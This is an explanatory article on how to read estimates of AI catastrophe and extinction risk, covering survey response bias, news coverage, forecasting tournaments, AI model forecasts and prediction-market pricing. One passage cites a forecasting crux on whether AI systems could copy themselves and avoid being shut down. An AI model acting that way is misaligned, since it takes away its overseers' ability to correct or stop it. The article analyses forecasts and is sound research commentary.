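The responses alone barely limit what share of all the researchers contacted could hold a given view. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which is near the low end of the 2023 results, they make up 6% of everyone contacted. The true share could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the people who didn't reply agree with them, to 91%, if all of them do. Narrowing that range requires some idea of how strongly people's opinions affect their decision to reply.

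To take an example with a strong effect, suppose 400 of 2,200 researchers are worried, meaning they put the risk at 10% or more. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others answer a survey about AI, it gets 120 worried replies and 180 unworried ones. Worried researchers then make up 40% of the respondents but only about 18% of the whole group.

In general, if the survey finds a share *p* and worried people are *k* times as likely to reply as others, the true share is *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)). With *p* at 40%, this gives:

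| How likely worried researchers are to reply, compared with others | True share who are worried |
|---|---|
| 3 times as likely | 18% |
| 2 times as likely | 25% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| Two thirds as likely | 50% |

The factor of three comes from Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI alignment lead, who raised it in the comments on Grace's post to argue against it. He was replying to a forum user, lilly, who thought the many researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. She noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and that the 2023 paper didn't give its rate until about page 20.

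Christiano considered a threefold effect implausibly large. The invitation was about progress in AI, and he saw no obvious reason why people's views on extinction would so strongly affect whether they accepted. Response rates differed between groups, such as academics and people in industry, by a factor of at most about 1.5. He thought an effect of that size was realistic in either direction, which would put the true share between about 30 and 50%.

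Grace replied that AI Impacts hadn't told people very specifically what the survey was about. She also asked lilly why she trusted her own impression that researchers weren't concerned. That impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, a much smaller sample than the survey's 2,778 and probably not a random one. But lilly was right that a survey with a 15% response rate can't rule out serious bias. lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying each of them $100. Grace said that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had replied.

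AI Impacts has run several checks since then. The most useful ones look for signs that unconcerned people leave when they discover what the survey is about:

- About 15% of the people who looked at any questions left without answering one. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.
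- Even if the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped an extinction question were exactly the least worried people, the medians would still be 5%.

These checks show that few people quit the survey partway through in disgust, but not why most people never opened it. The best evidence on that comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to warn the world about AI, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

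This is strong evidence that campaigners didn't create the 5% median. It's weaker evidence about the claim that 38 to 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, because two groups can have the same median but quite different shares of people at or above 10%. Even among people who have hardly considered the subject, those who find it vaguely frightening might be a bit more willing to spend fifteen minutes on the survey.

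Some researchers refuse because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two said that one of their reasons was to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace thinks this motive might account for at most about 10% of non-respondents. If she is right, if none of these people are worried, and if all the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, an observed share of 40% would fall to about 37%.

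Demographic differences seem to matter even less. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of the 2023 paper that most groups responded at similar rates. Women were about two thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation slightly lowered the overall estimate.

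The 5% median seems fairly reliable as a description of what people who publish on AI say when asked. Christiano's 30 to 50% seems a reasonable range for the share who would answer 10% or more, but it depends on his judgement about what sort of bias is plausible. He thought the main difficulty in interpreting the survey, more than non-response, was that typical researchers haven't thought seriously about AI's impacts, so their answers are closer to first reactions than to conclusions.

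### From the survey to the news

AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the 2023 results that the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similar". The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), left out "or similar", and the article described the outcome as an "extinction-level event". The article also said that a majority of respondents put the chance at 5% or more.

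A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and at least half gave 5% or less. Both groups can be majorities because the many people who answered exactly 5% count towards each. The same article could have carried the headline "Most AI researchers put extinction risk at 5% or lower", which would have been no less accurate.

The survey by Grace and colleagues could also have produced an optimistic headline, since 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. This is consistent with the rest of the survey, because 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A patient can likewise expect an operation to go well and still want to know about a 5% chance of dying from it. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. It is hard to convey in a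 headline that most respondents were unsure.

News stories about extinction also tend to leave out more ordinary dangers. More than half of the respondents to the Grace survey thought that six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including false information, worse inequality and authoritarian control of populations. TIME (2024) did mention some of these scenarios in its article on the survey, and explained who the respondents were.

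Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* concentrated instead on the people behind the survey. It connected AI Impacts with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has become increasingly concerned about AI. Critics of the movement say that speculation about the far future distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

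Responding to the suspicion that she might want to please her funders, Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on removing bias and then put it back. This is a decent argument that nobody rigged the answers, but the funders' interests may still help explain why a survey about AI progress has several questions about extinction. Those questions produce the numbers that reach the news, even though half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks before extinction came up.

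### Newer surveys and different experts

Results can also be old by the time anyone reports them. AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its report on the 2024 survey, in September 2026. As in earlier surveys, the respondents had published at top AI venues. The subtitle sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents.

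Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates the answers to December 2024, so they were about 21 months old when they came out. AI changed a great deal in those months. For example, the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics around 2054, but according to Todd it had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. A journalist who presented the survey as what researchers believe now would be reporting opinions formed before this progress.

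Other surveys define "expert" differently. MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts on which risks from AI deserve priority. That is about a tenth as many people as answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the difference in size matters less than how the organisers chose them. Whether someone is an expert on AI risk is a matter of opinion, whereas anyone can check whether a person has published at a particular conference. The survey represents the kind of specialists its organisers invited, and its results could differ from those of AI Impacts even if everyone in both surveys answered carefully.

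The choice of respondents has the largest effect in a February 2026 survey of people who were going to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about nearly the same event within 100 years, and their median was 5%.

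Some of this fivefold gap may come from the two years of AI progress between the surveys, but most of it probably comes from who answered. People who go to such a summit have usually studied the arguments about AI risk for years, which is a reason to take their estimate seriously. But they have also usually made a career of it because they found those arguments convincing, while people who read the same arguments and were unconvinced chose other work. You would therefore expect a high estimate from this group whether or not the arguments are good. A fair summary of the survey would attribute the 25% figure to AI safety leaders, not to experts in general.

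Some surveys measure what researchers want done about AI rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes one in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This result doesn't show that they think a catastrophe is likely. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% might consider that enough reason to slow down, while another who puts it at 20% might still oppose a pause because she expects less careful developers to carry on without her.

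## Forecasts from expert panels, superforecasters and AI models

Someone who answers a survey about AI may spend a minute or two on extinction and never return to the subject. Forecasting panels have far fewer participants, who each do much more work. The organisers choose the forecasters, define each event precisely, ask for written reasons and often pay for good work. They also give forecasters a chance to change their minds, by running several rounds or letting them argue with each other.

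Precise definitions leave little room to argue about whether a forecast event has happened. AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as similar. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. But neither definition covers a future in which people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines.

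Some panels don't involve debate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026), a study of 272 experts by MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which participants rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study had three rounds, and the anonymity limits the pressure to conform. The experts gave some risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a post about the study, explains that a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic. The Institute's threshold, 10% of humanity, is about 800 million people, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

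### The 2022 tournament

The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its numbers are now history. It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on various threats to humanity. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these two figures the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.) Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams, and could win money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. These were their median forecasts for AI:

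| Event caused by AI | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Same | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Same | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

IDM reported that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent", which was the median forecast of 29 AI experts. The median for the 88 superforecasters in the same tournament was 0.38%, about one-eighth as high, so the estimate readers see depends heavily on which group is quoted. The gap was wider for extinction by 2030, where the superforecasters' median was one in a million and the AI experts' was 200 times that.

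The participants' written reasons help explain the gap. Those who gave low numbers said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Those who gave high numbers listed ways AI could do it, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that it might need to succeed only once. Forecasters could give AI catastrophe a low probability and still take the risk seriously. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, AI got the largest share.

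The experts were not representative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested that guess, but with so many dropouts, the experts who stayed may well have had different views from those who left.

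Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they were unlikely to be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

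Several participants had a more ordinary explanation, which was that the discussion moved too slowly. One had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another wanted to set up calls because they had never seen people change their views in a slow comment thread. If they were right, a smaller group with more conversation should have done better.

### Why the two sides kept disagreeing

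In April and May 2023 the Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed, a method researchers call adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, neither group's median is an estimate of what any wider population thinks.

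The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median forecasts for an existential catastrophe by 2100 from two groups, one sceptical of the risk and one concerned about it. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that even these small changes had little to do with the arguments.

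Each group could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. (One reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.) The groups also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. The organisers asked them to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

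Much of the disagreement was about what happens after AI becomes powerful. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A question that ends in 2100 falls between those dates, so it makes the groups look especially far apart.

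The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covers more outcomes as well as a longer period, which might explain some of the agreement. The wider range of outcomes doesn't seem to be enough to explain it, though, because the medians for a less extreme outcome than existential catastrophe by 2100 were still 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned group.

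The groups also had different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. One commenter suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because they were arguing against historical precedent. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said that an argument that can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. Both points seem reasonable, which may be why eighty hours of work didn't settle the disagreement.

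### Paying forecasters when nobody can check the answer

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying people for predicting other forecasters' answers, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organiser divides the forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

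Suppose the prize is $100, minus $1 for every squared percentage point of error. The five people in the other group forecast 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, so their median is 3%. Ana, who can't see these numbers, forecasts 4%. She is one point away and gets $99. If she had said 10%, she would have been seven points away and received $100 − $49 = $51.

Ana does best by guessing the other group's median. If she believes the risk is 4% and thinks the others have studied the same evidence as carefully as she has, 4% is also her best guess of their median. The payment rule then gives her no reason to say anything else, even though nobody ever finds out the true answer.

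But suppose Ana believes the risk is 10% and expects the others to say 3%, because she knows that most forecasters find her reasons unconvincing. She would then expect to earn $51 by reporting 10% and $100 by reporting 3%. If she also cares about the truth for its own sake, her best report in the model that Karger and colleagues use is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she reports (10% + 3 × 3%) / 4 = 4.75%. If everyone with unusual views does this, the organiser will see a consensus that doesn't exist.

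Private information causes the same problem. Someone who has read an important article in a language few people know should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this risk. If each person has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that everyone misses it is about 0.5% in a team of 50 (0.9⁵⁰), compared with 28% in a team of 12.

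Forecasters could also agree on an answer after little or no research. In another example from the same paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century, and win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any research, or all say 100 million after a quick search, and no one would gain by changing their answer alone. Serious research might lead them to 500 million. That becomes the only stable answer if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and if everyone expects careful research to produce the same number. The adversarial collaboration showed that the second assumption is false for AI extinction.

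The method has done well in easier conditions. In June 2021, 1,284 people predicted things such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. One group could win $100 for predictions close to the real outcome, and another for predictions close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group's prizes were random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that the second group was predicting the answers of a separate expert panel rather than those of people like themselves. Also, few people have strong convictions about questions such as the price of oil at the end of the month.

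In a second exercise, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how various policies would affect deaths from Covid in the United States. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, but agreement between independent teams did not prevent a large shared error. In August 2020 their combined median forecast for American deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and about 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

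The 2022 tournament used a milder version for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Ana could forecast 10% and predict that the others would say 3% without losing money, so she had less reason to conform. She also had less reason to make her own forecast accurate, because her payment depended on her prediction of the others' forecasts.

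People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth at this had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. That top fifth was only five people, so this is weak evidence that better judges are less worried. Hadshar adds that superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whose views they may know better because they are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which would help anyone whose own view was close to the superforecasters' median.

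### Experts in 2026, and what "if AI progress is rapid" does to a forecast

The Institute now runs a standing panel instead of a single tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 (again, the death of more than 10% of humanity) at 1% assuming slow AI progress and 5% assuming rapid progress. Without any assumption about progress, the median forecasts were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

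The panel had 339 experts at its launch, but some of them will have skipped this wave or this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives neither the number who answered nor the spread of their answers, which could be wide. On another question, the panel's median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 was 60%, but the middle half of the experts ranged from 30% to 81%. (This happened in November 2026.) A median of 5% for catastrophe could come from a group that mostly agrees on 5% or from one in which a quarter of the members say 30%.

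In explaining their forecasts, both optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that fast AI progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. Some experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, but others did not.

The 2026 medians for 2050 and 2100 are less than half of those from 2022, when AI experts gave 5% and 12% for almost the same event. Experts may have become calmer as AI has improved, but a journalist couldn't conclude that from these figures. The Institute recruited different people, and the 30 AI experts in the tournament belonged to a group with close ties to effective altruism. Showing that opinions have changed would require asking the same people twice, which the panel's repeated waves make possible from now on.

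If progress can only be slow or rapid, a person's overall forecast must be the average of their forecasts for each case, weighted by how likely they think each is. The panel's medians for 2050 are 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress and 2% overall, which implies a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The medians for 2030 imply about 24%, but those for 2100 imply 38%, although all three refer to the same rapid progress by 2030. Readers therefore can't combine the panel's medians as if they were one person's beliefs. The mismatch doesn't mean that any expert was inconsistent, because progress could be somewhere in between, and a group's medians needn't average the way one person's forecasts must.

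The difference between two conditional forecasts also doesn't show what would happen if someone sped AI up or slowed it down. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with mask mandates in their paper on scoring. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate while being certain that masks save lives. With AI, the bias could go either way. Progress might be rapid because developers ignored safety, and their carelessness would then account for part of the extra risk. Or it might be rapid because early systems turned out to be safe and governments saw no need to intervene. To isolate the effect of a policy, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that a government adopts it immediately and that everything else stays the same.

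A question's wording can also change when a condition is added. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. Their earlier median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%, so Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled their forecast. But the later question didn't name a cause of extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% in the tournament. Some of them presumably still had AI in mind when they answered the later question, so the assumption's true effect is probably between zero and the reported increase.

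A conditional forecast is most useful when people can tell whether its condition has been met. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a particular test, and anyone can check that part of the condition by running the test. A condition such as "rapid progress" is much harder to recognise while it is happening.

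### Four AI models

The Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, takes forecasts from the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their unweighted median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than twice the human experts' medians.

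The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro must have averaged 6%. Since neither was above 7.5%, neither can have been below about 4.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together and one was far lower, which the median alone doesn't show.

The models also forecast the risk if AI progress were faster than predicted. Each model first predicted the highest score that any AI would have on the capabilities index six months later. For a score at the 75th percentile of these predictions, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47% into roughly 0.67%.

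In his column, Harford reported these forecasts as a less than 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which fits the launch figure, and "less than 5 per cent by 2050", which doesn't fit the launch figure of 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute reruns the models every week, which may explain the difference. If one of the middle two models had lowered its forecast by a little over two percentage points, the median would have fallen below 5%. Harford's site dates the column 22 October, but he last changed the text on 23 September, so he could have used a run from the two weeks after the launch.

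A simple mistake is about as plausible. Harford's 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 exactly matches the launch figure, which suggests he used the original numbers. He doesn't say in the column which run he used. Either way, anyone who read it in late October saw month-old forecasts from a source that changes weekly.

### How many opinions four models amount to

The Institute's four forecasts come from only two companies' models, which all learned from much of the same writing. If that writing is wrong about AI risk, the models may all be wrong in the same way. When the errors of *N* forecasters have a correlation of *r* with each other, their average forecast is as precise as the average of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, four models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and so are 241 models.

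In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0 to 70%. The models' close agreement may be weak evidence, because Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written and choices developers made in training. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, even though the models had no access to the web.

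Nobody knows how correlated the models' errors are. Close agreement doesn't prove that the correlation is high, since forecasters who are all correct also agree. Some of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher risks, with a typical model giving about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom. In the Institute's ensemble, Fable 5.1 gave at least three times the risk that Opus 5 did, although Anthropic made both. The ensemble's 6% by 2050 is three times the expert panel's 2%, which the models could have found in their web searches.

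Random variation is easier to measure. Kauk asked each model the same question five times and found that only about half of the variation in single answers reflected lasting differences between models and their settings, while the rest was chance. Averaging five answers raised that share to 85%. Small weekly changes in a four-model ensemble's forecasts could therefore be noise unless its operators average enough runs.

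Running the models more times can't remove an error they all learned from the same texts. To look for such an error, Kauk suggests keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and checking whether it still gives a similar answer. If it did, agreement between models would be better evidence than it is now, though the models could still share errors from the rest of their training data.

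## What the price in a thin prediction market means and how newsrooms quote it

Traders in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, while an expert on a panel or an AI model loses little by being wrong about AI catastrophe. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 10 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 15% chance has reason to buy it, because it is worth 15 cents to them on average. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% has reason to take the other side, paying 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Bets on the event push the 10-cent price up and bets against it push the price down, so it settles somewhere among the traders' beliefs.

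People who bet more have more influence on the price, so it isn't a simple average of traders' beliefs. Vincent, in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, describes it as a "wealth-weighted average belief". Suppose nine traders with $100 each think an event has a 2% chance, and a tenth trader with $10,000 thinks it has a 20% chance. The median belief is 2%, but the wealth-weighted average is about 18.5%.

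### Order books, spreads and volume

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, prices come from an order book, which is a list of offers to buy or sell at particular prices. A trade happens when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. The spread is the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller will accept.

In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. A "Yes" contract cost 11.1 cents and a "No" contract cost 96.8 cents. Buying "No" at 96.8 cents is equivalent to selling "Yes" at 3.2 cents, so the 7% was the midpoint between 3.2 and 11.1. A trader who believed the chance was between 4% and 10% had no reason to accept either offer. "Between 3 and 11%" would have described the market more fairly. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe are also in the low single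 digits, where the spread between buying and selling prices can easily be larger than the probability.

Volume is the total value of all trades since a market opened. It can be large even when little money is available near the current price, because the same money can change hands many times. In June 2026, CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026) reported a volume of $2.29 million for a Polymarket contract on whether the AI industry would suffer a bust that year. But the contract had only 235 traders and $14,950 in liquidity, which is roughly the money available to trade against. The volume was about 150 times the liquidity, so a journalist who mentioned only the volume would make the market look much deeper than it was.

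A prediction market can make the news with little trading volume. In *Don't just put the chart on the screen*, whirligigbear (2026) looked up a Polymarket contract on an American strike on Colombia after the Wall Street Journal had published charts from several such markets. The contract's total volume was $135,696 after twelve days, or about $11,000 a day. By comparison, daily trading in the shares of a struggling chocolate retailer worth $18 million was about $80,000. whirligigbear thought someone could have temporarily manipulated the contract's price with a few thousand dollars.

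### The cost of moving a price

On small markets there may be nobody to trade with, so some exchanges use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase. The best-known version is the logarithmic rule that the economist Robin Hanson invented. A number *b* sets the market's depth. At a price of *p*, each additional "Yes" contract raises the price by about *p*(1 − *p*)/*b*. Adding up what a buyer pays for all the contracts needed to move the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ gives a total cost of:

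*b* · ln((1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁))

A buyer therefore pays *b* × ln(0.97/0.90), or about 0.075*b*, to move a price from 3% to 10%. That is about $7.50 if *b* is 100 and about $750 if *b* is 10,000. The website's chart would look the same in both cases, and a reporter could truthfully write that the probability of catastrophe had more than tripled.

Pushing the price back down takes 16 times as much money as pushing it up did. With *b* at 100, the $7.50 buys about 128 "Yes" contracts at an average of 6 cents each. Someone who thinks 3% was right has to buy 128 "No" contracts at an average of 94 cents, which costs about $120. If no catastrophe happens, they get the $120 back, and their profit is only the first buyer's $7.50.

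Someone also has to pay for the market's depth. A market maker that opens at 50% can lose up to *b* × ln 2, which is $69 if *b* is 100 and about $6,900 if *b* is 10,000. People who create questions for fun will usually choose the smaller *b*. In an order book, the cost of moving the price depends instead on the current offers, and traders may add new ones if the price moves too far, but a low price is still cheaper to raise than to lower.

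### Why a high price for doom can last

Traders have even less reason to correct a price if the payoff takes decades to arrive. Suppose a contract on an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 trades at 10 cents, and you are certain the catastrophe won't happen. You can pay 90 cents for "No" now and collect $1 in 24 years, a return of about 0.4% a year. If safe bonds pay 4% a year, the same 90 cents would grow to $2.31, so you would make more money from the bonds even though you are sure the market is wrong.

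The bet beats the bonds only if "No" costs less than 39 cents, which requires a "Yes" price above 61 cents. The delay also discourages people who want to bet on catastrophe. Someone who believes the true chance is 10% should pay only about 4 cents for "Yes", because a 10% chance of a dollar in 2050 is worth about that much today. This person would do better to stay out of the market at any "Yes" price between about 4 and 65 cents. If a few enthusiasts buy "Yes" to make a point and push the price to 20 cents, people who disagree have no financial reason to push it back.

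An exchange could largely solve this problem by paying a market rate of interest on the money it holds. Shorter deadlines also help, but less than one might expect, because betting against a 5% chance of extinction with three and a half years to go earns only about 1.5% a year.

### Why it can also be too low

Extinction contracts can also be priced too low, because nobody could collect the winnings if extinction happened. A "Yes" contract held until then is worthless even to someone who thinks extinction is likely, while "No" pays in every future in which anyone can spend the money. If traders cared only about their final payout, they would all buy "No", and the price of "Yes" would fall towards zero whatever they believed. A trader can still buy "Yes" at 5 cents and hope to sell it at 8 before the deadline, but that is a bet on other people's opinions rather than on extinction.

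People who use these markets have raised the problem themselves. The LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck argues that prices for AI extinction "trade more like opinion polls", because holders of "Yes" can't win and holders of "No" can earn better returns elsewhere. A commenter told Kendiukhov, who had created several markets about AI doom, that the markets were effectively polls weighted by each person's play money.

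Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a question about extinction by 2030 that closes in 2027 without an answer and gives all traders their play money back. Until then, gains and losses count towards a trader's wealth, so someone who buys "Yes" can profit by selling if the price rises. At one point the question's price was 13%, while an ordinary question about the same event was at 5%. This gap is consistent with worthless payouts keeping prices down, but Yudkowsky's question may also attract people who share his views. Because it never resolves on the facts, nothing forces its price towards the true probability.

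A better remedy is to give the person who expects doom their money up front. Suppose a sceptic gives a believer $100 today, and the believer promises to repay $185 in ten years if humanity still exists. At 4% interest an ordinary loan would grow to $148, so the other $37 compensates the sceptic for the risk that nobody will be around to repay. The terms are fair if the chance of extinction is 20%, since 80% of $185 is $148. People should want to borrow if they think the risk is higher than that, and to lend if they think it is lower.

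This is only a partial remedy, because people fail to repay loans for many reasons. If the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the believer will go bankrupt or refuse to pay, the same terms are fair even with no risk of extinction. A believer who can borrow from a bank at less than 6.3% a year also has no reason to accept. Such bets are usually private agreements between two people who trust each other, so they don't produce a market price to quote.

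If a contract covered a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, most winners would be alive to collect, if the exchange and banks still worked. The payout problem would be smaller, but the money would still be tied up for decades. A long-range extinction contract has both problems, and nobody knows how much each one moves the price, so readers can't correct it by adding or subtracting a few points.

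### The questions people can bet on

Most of the public questions about AI catastrophe are on Manifold and Metaculus, two sites where nobody can win money by answering them. Manifold is a market that uses a play currency called mana (Ṁ), which users can buy but can't cash out. AI Impacts explains that Metaculus scores forecasters on their accuracy and combines their forecasts into a "community prediction", giving some people more weight than others. Because Metaculus isn't a market, its percentages aren't prices and have no trading volume.

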